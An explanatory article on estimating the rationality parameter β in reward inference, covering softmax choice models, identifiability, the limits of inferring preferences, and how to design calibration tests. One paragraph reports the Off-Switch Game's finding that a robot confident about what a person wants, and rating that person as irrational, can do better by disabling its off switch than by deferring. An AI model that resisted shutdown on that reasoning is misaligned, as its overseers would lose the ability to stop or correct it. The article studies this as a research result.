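# Can we reliably estimate how rational a human teacher is?

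## What the rationality parameter is and why reward inference uses it

Reward inference uses a person's choices to estimate how much they value each possible outcome. Engineers use it when they cannot write down what they want a machine to do, such as what makes a summary good or how close a robot arm may come to someone's face. A human teacher compares two results, demonstrates the task or stops the machine partway, and the machine uses this evidence to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Because teachers make mistakes, any such method needs an assumption about how closely their choices follow their values. The usual assumption represents this with a single number, the rationality parameter, which most authors write as β.

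Suppose a system shows a teacher two summaries, A and B, and the teacher picks A. The teacher may value A far more than B, or may value them almost equally and have picked nearly at random. The teacher may also have skimmed B and would have preferred it on a second reading. How much the system should change its estimate of the rewards depends on how often this teacher gets such choices wrong.

### The softmax rule

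The softmax rule makes an option's chance of being the teacher's choice proportional to the exponential of β times its value. If r(c) is the reward that the teacher attaches to option c, then

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. With only two options this reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

Statisticians know the two-option form as the Bradley-Terry model, and writers on AI often call the general rule Boltzmann rationality. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random. As β goes to infinity the teacher never errs. For a reward difference of 1, the values in between look like this:

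| β | P(A) when r(A) − r(B) = 1 | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 |

The same formula also lets a system infer rewards from choices. For any guess about the rewards, it gives the probability of the choice the teacher actually made, which is called the likelihood of the choice under that guess. Suppose a system starts with two equally plausible guesses, that A is worth one unit more than B or that B is worth one unit more than A. The teacher compares the pair four times and picks A three times. The system should now favour the first guess at odds of 2.7 to 1 if β is 0.5, and 55 to 1 if β is 2.

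The rule also implies that errors are more common when the options are close in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends it on that ground, while granting that it misses much of how people decide. The rule is less believable when the options are far apart. With β = 1 and a gap of ten units, it predicts one wrong choice in about 22,000, but a person answering a long list of questions would probably make more mistakes than that. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem by assuming a lapse rate of 10%, meaning that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which caps P(A) at 95%.

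Many other rules also make an option more likely to be chosen as its value rises, and the case for the softmax rule rests mostly on how little it assumes about the teacher. Suppose an observer knows only how far, on average, the reward of the teacher's choices falls short of the best available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that, of all the choice patterns with that average shortfall, the softmax rule has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most random and adds no further assumption. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The softmax rule is therefore a sensible default for an observer who knows nothing else about the teacher, but this result is not evidence that people choose this way.

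*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out a more mechanical derivation from economics. It assumes that the chooser perceives each option's value with a random error and picks the one that looks best. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow the softmax rule exactly, with β equal to 1. On this reading, β measures how large the differences in value are relative to these errors.

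### Comparisons, demonstrations and stop commands as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's main contribution was to show that the softmax rule covers far more than questions of the form "A or B?". In their formalism, reward-rational choice, a piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options. A "grounding function" translates each option into something the robot could do, so every option has a reward and the rule applies. Comparisons are the easy case, since the options are the two results on the screen. The formalism also covers spoken instructions, physical corrections to a robot's arm, and the state of a room. For example, shoes lined up by the door are a sign that somebody chose to line them up.

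A teacher who presses a stop button never sees a list of alternatives, so the system has to assume one. Jeon and colleagues assume two options. If the teacher presses the button, the robot follows its path up to that moment and then stands still, and if the teacher doesn't, the robot completes the path. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the teacher sees the planned path and picks the best point on it to stop. Under this second assumption, a stop at the tenth step is also evidence that the tenth step was a better place to stop than the ninth, which would be a mistake if the teacher was merely slow to react. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the system has to guess the set of options, a wrong guess can spoil the inference whatever the value of β.

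Stop commands also show that β can affect more than the accuracy of an estimate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch and a human who uses the switch with softmax-like noise. Its example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. In the model, a robot with little uncertainty about what the human wants and a low estimate of the human's rationality does better by going ahead regardless or switching itself off than by letting the human decide. Whether such a robot defers to people would therefore depend partly on its estimate of β.

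Demonstrations need the most care because actions have later consequences. Jeon and colleagues treat a whole demonstrated path as one choice among all the paths the teacher could have shown, with the total reward along the path in the exponent. Ghosal and colleagues object that nobody can select an entire path in advance in a partly random world, so they apply the rule to each action in turn. The exponent must then use the action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. For example, a teacher might steer a robot past a coin worth 1 and into an empty corridor that leads to a prize worth 10. With β = 1 and immediate rewards, the rule gives the corridor a probability of only 0.27, and a system that uses this rule will tend to conclude that the teacher dislikes coins. With long-run values of 10 and 1, the probability is 0.9999, so the system has no reason to infer a dislike of coins.

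*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the same switch in its notation. It uses exp(β × reward) for a one-off choice and exp(β × Q) for each choice in a sequence, where Q, the action value, is the total reward to expect after taking an action. That total depends on how well the teacher will act afterwards, and papers make different assumptions about this. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, simulates its demonstrators with action values that assume perfect choices from the next step on. Ghosal and colleagues use "soft" action values, which assume that the teacher will keep choosing noisily. So a β of 1 describes somewhat different people in the two models, and neither has to match a β of 1 for comparisons, where β multiplies the reward of a finished result.

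### How practitioners set β

Most systems that learn from human preferences do not estimate β. Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, left β out of their preference formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, took the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other, which holds only if β is 1. Recent papers still omit β. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes the standard recipe for training a reward model as minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the two-option softmax curve, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026),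 a tutorial, teaches the same loss.

When β appears, researchers generally choose it by hand. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work either left it out or fixed it at a heuristic value for every type of feedback. *MAVRL*, however, has separate settings for demonstrations and preferences. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which infers the values behind AI agents' actions, repeated its analysis at several settings of β. Changing β affected the sharpness of the predicted choices and the scale of the inferred values, but not the main finding. The study ultimately used β = 1.

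A flexible reward model can compensate for the default of β = 1 by rescaling its rewards, because β and the size of the rewards enter the formula only as a product. But the default treats every teacher alike. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the better answer, whether the teacher is a careful expert or a contractor who spends a few seconds on each query. Teachers make many errors, or at least often disagree. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after screening. If they had all held the same values and every pair had been equally hard, each labeler would have picked the better response about 84% of the time. Neither condition is realistic, and agreement rates alone cannot separate noise from differences in taste.

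Some recent work lets β vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns the annotator's rationality as a function of context, together with the reward. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate how likely each answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, then lower β towards 0 for suspect answers and raise it towards 1 for the rest. In their method, β is a weight on each answer rather than a measurement of the person who gave it.

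### Inverse temperature

Psychologists, by contrast, have long fitted this parameter to individual people. They call it the inverse temperature, after the physics formula in which more heat means more disorder. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the practice with a task in which a participant chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%, without knowing these odds. After each choice, the participant's estimate of the chosen machine's value moves a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the outcome. The softmax rule then turns the estimated values into choices. Once the estimates have settled near 0.2 and 0.8, a participant with β = 5 picks the better machine about 95% of the time and a participant with β = 1 about 65% of the time.

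*Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, an introduction for psychologists, explains that the fitted β is a single number for a whole session and captures how noisy one individual's choices were. Reward inference needs very nearly the same information about a teacher. The main difference is what the researcher knows beforehand. The psychologist sets the payouts and wants to learn about the person, whereas a system inferring rewards doesn't know the payouts and needs the person's β to estimate them.

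Papers define the rationality parameter differently, so anyone who borrows numbers from them has to check the notation first. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, the parameter is a true temperature, τ, which divides the value, so a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 2. *Anterior insular cortex glutamate-glutamine (Glx) levels predict general psychopathology* also calls its parameter τ and a "temperature" but multiplies the value by it, so its τ is an ordinary β. *The Role of Prospection in Steep Temporal Reward Discounting in Gambling Addiction* uses the letter β but divides by it, as do Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for whom β = 0 is a perfectly rational human. In papers on language models, β usually describes the model's choices, not the teacher's. It is the weight of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and Zeng and colleagues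 show that it enters the resulting softmax formula as 1/β.

### What an estimate would have to satisfy

Psychologists can fit β to a person whose payouts they control. Researchers can try the same with a teacher by setting a test with known rewards, fitting β, and then using that value when the rewards are unknown. Ghosal and colleagues did this and recommend it, partly because they found that overestimating a teacher's rationality can make the inferred reward much less accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that such a test is feasible for most tasks, and they consider how to estimate β in practice an unsolved problem.

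For the plan to work, β must be identifiable, meaning that unlimited answers of the kind the test collects would determine a single value. It must also be stable. If the same teacher scores 1 on Monday and 3 on Thursday with no change in the task, the scores reflect the teacher's mood or measurement error. Finally, the value must carry over from the test, where the experimenter tells the teacher what each outcome is worth, to the real task, where the outcomes matter to the teacher and nobody else knows their worth. This last condition is the hardest to check because the real task has no known rewards to compare against.

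## Separating the teacher's rationality from the size of the rewards

From comparisons, we can estimate only the product of β and the reward difference. Suppose a teacher compares summaries A and B many times and picks A 88% of the time. The teacher could have β = 1 and value A two units more than B, or have β = 2 and value A one unit more. The product is 2 in both cases, and 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88.

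Collecting more answers does not help separate β from the size of the rewards. If we divide β by any positive number and multiply every reward by the same number, every choice probability stays the same, however many options the teacher has. Even ten million answers would only give us a very precise estimate of the product of β and the rewards. Demonstrations have the same problem when the exponent is β times the total reward of a path, because doubling every reward doubles every total, which halving β cancels.

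Kaufmann and colleagues conclude in their survey that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, meaning a reward function that the system already knows. They cite Bengs and Hüllermeier (2019), but *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model* describes a slightly different ambiguity. Each option has a positive score, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that score. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change these chances, so Bengs and Hüllermeier set the largest score to 1. Under the softmax rule, a score is exp(β × reward), so multiplying every score by a constant amounts to adding a constant to every reward. Their convention therefore fixes where zero lies on the reward scale but does not determine β. The survey's conclusion is still right for comparisons, because the choice probabilities depend on β and the rewards only through their product.

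### What comparisons still reveal

The log odds that a teacher prefers one option to another equal β times the reward difference. For a single teacher, β is the same in every comparison, so it cancels out of ratios of log odds. If the teacher prefers A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the log odds are 2 and 1, and the reward gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C whatever β is. The rule also predicts that this teacher will prefer A to C 95% of the time, which the system can check. For many decisions these ratios are enough, because the best option stays the best when all rewards double.

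The ratios depend on the teacher making mistakes. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student after asking professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student and papers on benchmarks 5. If the application papers were worth only 6, a different conference would be the best choice, so the system has to know how large the gap is. A professor with β = 50 would prefer the application papers practically every time in either case, so the answers would reveal the order but not the size of the gap. A professor with β = 0.01 errs at a rate that depends on the gap, and Freedman and colleagues note that such a professor is sometimes the better one to ask. But this professor would prefer the application papers 50.75% of the time if they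 are worth 8 and 50.25% if they are worth 6, and it would take roughly 40,000 answers to tell these rates apart.

Comparisons can also show how much more rational one teacher is than another, if both have the same rewards. If one teacher prefers A to B 73% of the time and another does 88% of the time, the second has twice the β. Freedman and colleagues prove that this works for any number of teachers who judge the same pair. They tested it in simulation on two teachers whose true values were 0.01 and 1. After scaling the larger estimate to 1, they found a mean squared error of 0.061 and called the procedure accurate. The typical error is therefore about 0.25, which is small enough to tell a careful teacher from one who answers almost at random, but far too large to measure the ratio between them, since the smaller value was only 0.01.

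The condition of shared rewards is hard to meet with people. A teacher who cares half as much about the difference between A and B gives the same answers as one who cares fully and has half the β. A system that assumes shared rewards will therefore mistake mild preferences for carelessness. Freedman and colleagues warn that rationality estimates could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system using biased estimates might consult some groups less often. Differences in how much people care about the options could be one source of this bias.

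### Four ways to fix the scale

One known reward difference is enough to recover β, because β is the log odds of the teacher choosing A over B divided by the difference in their rewards. If A is worth exactly one unit more than B to this teacher, β equals the log odds. The available remedies all supply a reward difference, but they get it from different sources.

The simplest remedy is a convention, such as setting the worst outcome's value to 0 and the best outcome's to 1. For one teacher and one fixed set of outcomes, this only chooses the units. It becomes misleading when the resulting β is treated as a trait of the person, because β then also depends on which outcomes are included. Suppose a teacher with β = 1 judges three outcomes to be worth 0, 1 and 2. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the fitted β is 2. If a fourth outcome worth 10 is added, the fitted β becomes 10, although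 the teacher has not changed. Comparing two teachers in this way also assumes that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to both.

Freedman and colleagues' case study shows how little a value of β means without its units. They treat types of COVID-19 test as "teachers" of differing reliability and give laboratory PCR tests a β of 2.54. That β implies 93% accuracy when two outcomes are one unit apart, but only one error in about 190 million comparisons when they are 7.5 units apart, the distance between the best and worst symptoms in their utility table.

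A system can also start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards, and update it with data. Ghosal and colleagues mention this as a practical alternative to their own method. The system fits β to choices made under unknown rewards, averaging over the rewards the teacher might have, but the prior determines the resulting estimate. Suppose the teacher has compared hundreds of outcomes, and the fitted products of β and reward have a standard deviation of 2. Then β comes out near 2 if the prior gives rewards a standard deviation of 1, and near 1 if it gives them a standard deviation of 2. Both estimates fit the answers equally well, so more answers about the same outcomes cannot correct a prior with the wrong standard deviation. The estimate is only as reliable as the reasons for believing the prior, such as earlier measurements of how much similar people valued similar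 outcomes.

In a calibration task, the experimenter sets the rewards. If A earns one point more than B and the teacher picks A 88% of the time, β is 2 per point. Ghosal and colleagues fit β this way by maximum likelihood, separately for comparisons, demonstrations and stop commands. The experimenter doesn't have to guess how strongly the teacher feels about summaries, but does have to assume that the teacher adopts the assigned points as goals. The real task has no points, so using this β there also requires assuming that one unit of the inferred reward influences the teacher as much as one point did in the calibration task.

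The remaining option is to record something besides the choice, and response time is the most studied candidate. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people decided faster when they had a stronger preference, and uses response times to learn rewards from fewer queries. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the drift-diffusion model to explain this link. In the model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about the two options and answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries. The average speed of accumulation, called the drift, is higher when the options differ more in value.

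Response times can separate the two teachers from the start of this section. Assume that the drift equals the reward difference and that the noise has a standard size. In this model, β then equals the distance between the boundaries:

| Teacher | Reward difference (drift) | Distance between boundaries (β) | Picks A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares less, decides carefully | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
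| Cares more, decides hastily | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 |

The choices are identical, but the hasty teacher answers four times as fast, so response times can separate caution from drift. But drift is also a product: it depends on both the reward difference and how efficiently a person takes in information. The method therefore has to assume that a given reward difference produces the same drift in everyone. A person who takes in information twice as efficiently would have twice the drift for the same reward difference, and the system would wrongly estimate that person's preferences as stronger.

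*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a model cannot adapt to every new kind of person from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. Its model sets the drift equal to the reward difference and places the boundaries at −½ and ½ for everyone. Because the boundaries are one unit apart, β is 1 for every teacher by construction. This may be a reasonable simplification for learning rewards, but it means the model cannot be used to estimate how rational a particular teacher is. Raw response times also include reading time, and with two long summaries on the screen, most of the delay may have nothing to do with deciding.

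### When the choice rule is unknown as well

All of these remedies assume the softmax rule and treat β as the only unknown in how the teacher chooses. Without the rule, the ambiguity is far worse and extends beyond the units of reward. For example, a teacher with a negative β tends to choose the worse option. A teacher with β = −2 who values B one unit more than A also picks A 88% of the time. The answers can't rule out this teacher, so researchers do so in advance by requiring β to be at least 0.

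*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this point. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Given any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. The result holds even if the system knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help. It also follows from earlier work on corrupted reward signals that the system cannot guarantee low regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. Whatever the system does, its regret would be at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

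Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings and, with the shared cards, has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and thinks, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he must have the tens. Alice acts sensibly under both explanations, but her rewards under one are the exact negative of her rewards under the other. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann grant this, but point out that interpreting such behaviour already requires many assumptions about people.

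The usual answer to a problem of this kind is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they construct three explanations that are simple and useless:

- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
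- The person hates doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always picks the worst action.

Each of these three explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so these three are close to the simplest possible. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule them out. Armstrong later said in a talk that the simplest accounts of human behaviour tend to be ones in which people are fully rational and always make the best decision available.

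The weaker half of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation, with human goals and human biases, is clearly more complicated than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann need this claim to show that simplicity would mislead, but they offer it as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that an exact account of even one bias contains a lot of detail, that cultures and individuals disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for telling preferences from biases. These points show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives. If people act by pursuing goals imperfectly, a program that describes the goals and the imperfections might still be the shortest description of their behaviour.

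The reversed-sign problem does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the reward in any explanation and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few symbols. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think that a teacher wants good summaries and mostly recognises them, rather than that the teacher wants bad summaries and mostly fails to pick them. A system has to assume the form of the choice rule and the sign of β before it can estimate β.

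### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Few people seriously doubt that Alice's friends could work out what she wants. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that the theorem is relevant but does not justify radical scepticism. It shows that a system needs some assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation alone, and the open question is how many. In his optimistic scenario, a few are enough. Programmers label a few examples as biases, such as a case of anchoring (in which an irrelevant number sways a person's judgement), and specify that people are at least weakly rational. The system can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a matter of taste, and much less similar to other biases such as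 hindsight bias. A system trained on a few labels would then classify the labelled cases correctly but misclassify others, however intelligent it was. The method of Horter and colleagues, which has a language model flag answers that look biased, in effect relies on the optimistic scenario being right.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, put the reply to an experimental test. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving through small grid worlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. The others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, misjudged risks or chose noisily, and some combined noise with a bias. A neural network had to learn the demonstrator's planner from 8,000 demonstrations and infer the rewards. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the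 available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards:

| What the system assumed about the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward, average |
|---|---|
| Same planner everywhere, rewards known in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Same planner everywhere, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Softmax noise and no bias | 79.7% |
| Perfectly optimal | 67.0% |
| Same planner everywhere, nothing else | 2.6% |

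The system that assumed only a constant planner learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, as we would expect from the theorem. Yet it predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the system that also assumed near-optimality. A good fit to a teacher's choices is therefore poor evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

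One further assumption raised the average from 2.6% to 86.4%, which strongly supports the reply, at least in this setting. But Shah and colleagues built the demonstrators themselves, so the assumption of a constant planner was true by design and the assumption of near-optimality was true of most of them. They concede that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. The flexible approach also did worse with the optimal demonstrator. The system obtained 98.1% of the reward with an exact planning model, compared with 86.9% with a neural network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that for the foreseeable future systems need both some built-in knowledge of human biases and some freedom to learn.

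A calibration task for β assumes, like the best system in the table, that the teacher chooses in the same way whether or not the rewards are known. It needs much less data because it estimates one number, whereas the network had to learn an entire planner from 7,000 examples. However, the softmax rule must already describe the teacher reasonably well, because a single number cannot represent temptation, short-sightedness or misjudged risk.

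## Designing a calibration test and deciding how many answers it needs

Ghosal and colleagues ran a calibration task with seven people. Each participant saw a grid of coloured tiles and a key listing the points for each colour. For each comparison, they saw two paths across the grid, with a count of the steps spent on each colour, and chose which path was better under those points. The points changed after every five comparisons. Participants could practise and ask questions beforehand, and had unlimited time for each answer.

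The general procedure has four steps:

1. Assign a reward to each outcome and explain it to the teacher.
2. Check that the teacher has understood, using questions that will not count towards β.
3. Pose comparisons in which one option is worth d more than the other, and record whether the teacher picks it.
4. Find the β that makes the recorded answers most probable.

Under the softmax rule, the teacher picks the better option with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), and the likelihood of a whole test is the product of the probabilities of its answers. If d is the same in every comparison, the likelihood is highest when β equals the observed log odds of a right answer divided by d:

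fitted β = ln(right answers / wrong answers) / d.

For example, a teacher who gets 18 of 20 comparisons right when the options differ by 2 points has a fitted β of ln(9)/2, or about 1.1 per point.

### How much one answer reveals

Some comparisons reveal much more about β than others. After a right answer, the logarithm of the likelihood changes with β at the rate d(1 − p), and after a wrong answer at the rate −dp. The average of the squared rate is called the Fisher information. It measures how sharply an answer distinguishes nearby values of β:

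p · d²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · d²p² = d²p(1 − p).

With n answers, the standard error of the fitted β is roughly 1/√(n · d²p(1 − p)). A larger d increases d² but makes mistakes rarer, which shrinks p(1 − p). To find the best d, we can write x for β × d, so that d²p(1 − p) becomes x²p(1 − p)/β². This is largest when x · tanh(x/2) = 2, which gives x ≈ 2.4 and p ≈ 92%.

| β × d | Teacher is right | Information × β² | Answers needed for a 10% standard error |
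|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 240 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 250 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 4,700 |

Careful and careless teachers give similar answers both when the options are nearly equal, because they choose almost at random, and when the options are very different, because almost everyone chooses correctly. The comparisons in Ghosal and colleagues' study were probably too easy, since participants answered them close to optimally. The points and step counts were on the screen, so the task was mostly arithmetic. The answers were enough to conclude that β was high, but not to estimate its value.

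### Twenty answers or two hundred

With n answers at the best value of d, the standard error as a share of β is about 1/√(0.44n). That is 34% with 20 answers (the number Ghosal and colleagues used per person), 15% with 100, and 10% with about 230. Participants in their study took about 45 minutes, including instructions, to give 25 comparisons and 25 demonstrations. At that pace, 230 answers would take more than three hours. A system that also learns from demonstrations or stop commands would need a separate test for each of those kinds of feedback.

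The formula is also too optimistic for short tests, because the estimate then depends on a handful of mistakes. Here are the possible results for a teacher whose true β is 1 and who answers 20 comparisons with d = 2.4:

| Mistakes in 20 answers | Probability | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | infinite |
| 1 | 32% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.58 |
| 5 or more | 2% | 0.46 or less |

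A single mistake can therefore change the estimate from 1.23 to 0.92. If the teacher makes no mistakes, every increase in β makes the answers more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and the fitted β is infinite. A system that used this value would treat the teacher's next answer as certain proof of a preference. A perfect score is more likely when the questions are too easy. A teacher who is right 98% of the time has about a 70% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly.

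A perfect score still gives a lower bound on β. In this example, a teacher with a β below 0.76 would get all 20 answers right less than 5% of the time, so the experimenter can report 0.76 as the bound. The experimenter could instead continue the test until the teacher has made, say, ten mistakes, which would take about 120 answers on average. A prior on β also keeps the estimate finite, but the result then depends partly on the prior.

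### Choosing questions before β is known

The best d is 2.4/β, which the experimenter cannot calculate without knowing β. A moderately wrong guess is tolerable. If the experimenter guesses that β is 1 and sets d at 2.4, they need about 390 answers for a 10% standard error if β is really 0.5, and about 540 if it is 2. But they need about 1,800 answers if β is really 0.2, and about 2,600 if it is 3.

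Perception researchers have a similar problem when they measure how the share of right answers rises as a signal gets stronger, because the slope of that curve plays the same role as β. According to Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, researchers often assume one slope for everybody because estimating it for each person takes many more trials. *Psychophysical measurements in children* suggests that measuring a whole curve accurately may take over 100 trials at each of five or more signal strengths, and warns that poorly motivated adults are hard to keep engaged for that long. Calibrating β should be somewhat easier, because the experimenter can assume that options with equal rewards split the choices evenly, whereas a perception experiment must also find where the curve lies.

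Adaptive designs use the answers so far to choose the next question. The simplest is a staircase. A common version makes the question harder after two right answers in a row and easier after every mistake. It settles at the difficulty where the teacher has a 50% chance of getting two answers in a row right, which means getting each one right 71% of the time. This is a poor level for measuring β, because a 10% standard error would take about 620 answers. Requiring eight right answers in a row would raise the level to 92%, but the questions could then get harder at most twice in a test of 20 answers.

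*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes later methods that choose each question by how much information it is expected to provide. A program keeps a probability for every candidate value of β, updates these probabilities after each answer, and then picks the d with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to β = 0.5 and β = 2 and asks a question with d = 2. A mistake would shift the odds to 15 to 1 in favour of 0.5, while a right answer would shift them to only 1.3 to 1 in favour of 2. The program takes both possible answers into account for each d it could use.

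*Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* reports simulations in which psi, a method of this kind, estimated slopes better than its competitors. The simulations may overstate psi's advantage, because psi assumed a curve of the same form as the one that generated the answers, and nobody knows the correct form for a real teacher.

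### Errors that more answers cannot remove

The sample sizes above are best cases because they assume that the softmax rule holds exactly and that β stays constant throughout the test. If either assumption is false, the estimate can settle on a misleading value no matter how many answers the teacher gives.

Lapses are a simple example. A teacher with a β of 1 who answers at random 10% of the time is right in 87.5% of comparisons with d = 2.4, so the basic formula gives a β of 0.81. A few very easy questions would reveal the lapses, because a teacher with a β of 1 and no lapses should almost never miss a difference of 10 points. A test designed only to measure β would leave these questions out, because they reveal little about it. A variant of psi in Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* can allow for an unknown lapse rate, and measures that rate only as far as this helps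 estimate the slope.

β may also vary from question to question, as it does in the method of Horter and colleagues. Imagine a teacher who has a β of 2 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. A long test with d = 1 would give a fitted β of 1.11, while one with d = 2.4 would give 0.83. Both results would look precise, but neither describes how the teacher answers either kind of question. Asking questions with several values of d at least gives the experimenter a chance to notice that no single β fits them all.

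### Whether people adopt an assigned reward

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration assumes an experimenter can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. Two studies provide some evidence on this, although they examined what people's preferences depend on, not how rational each person is. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022) taught people the rewards in a delivery game and asked them to compare short stretches of driving. In this game, each move loses a point or two, a coin earns 1, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) used the same game to test whether training and wording change people's answers.

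Many participants did not learn the game well enough. In the 2025 study, people drove on practice maps before the comparisons and took a comprehension survey afterwards. The researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another. They excluded people who scored low on the survey or who ever preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that didn't. Excluding people for choosing the sheep makes sense if the aim is clean data, but in a calibration test it would bias β upwards, because choosing a clearly worse option is the kind of error β is supposed to measure. The comprehension check should therefore use separate questions from those used to estimate β.

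Even the participants who passed often did not choose the route with more points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave one group of ten people no instructions on how to choose. A rule that always picks the route with more points predicted only 54% of their answers. When the rule also counted the points still available from where the van ends up, it predicted 69%. Knox and colleagues had found a similar pattern. The participants may well have adopted the reward, but they applied it to the whole game instead of the few moves on the screen.

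An experimenter who used only the points earned so far would therefore have the wrong d for many comparisons. As a rough illustration, suppose every pair of routes differs by one unit under either rule. Agreement of 54% would then mean a β of about 0.15, and agreement of 69% a β of about 0.8, so the experimenter would mistake sensible players for nearly random ones. Knox and colleagues show that the two rules agree when both routes start at the same place and run to the end of the task, as long as chance doesn't affect where a move leads. Calibration comparisons should have this form where possible.

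Clear instructions help people apply the intended rule, but only partly. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to choose the route with more points so far, that rule predicted 76% of their answers, but their average agreement with it was only 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 among people trained to count future points too. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the share of answers that the points-so-far rule predicted rose from 55% to 65%. The groups had only nine or ten people each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a fitted β evidently depends on the instructions as well as the person.

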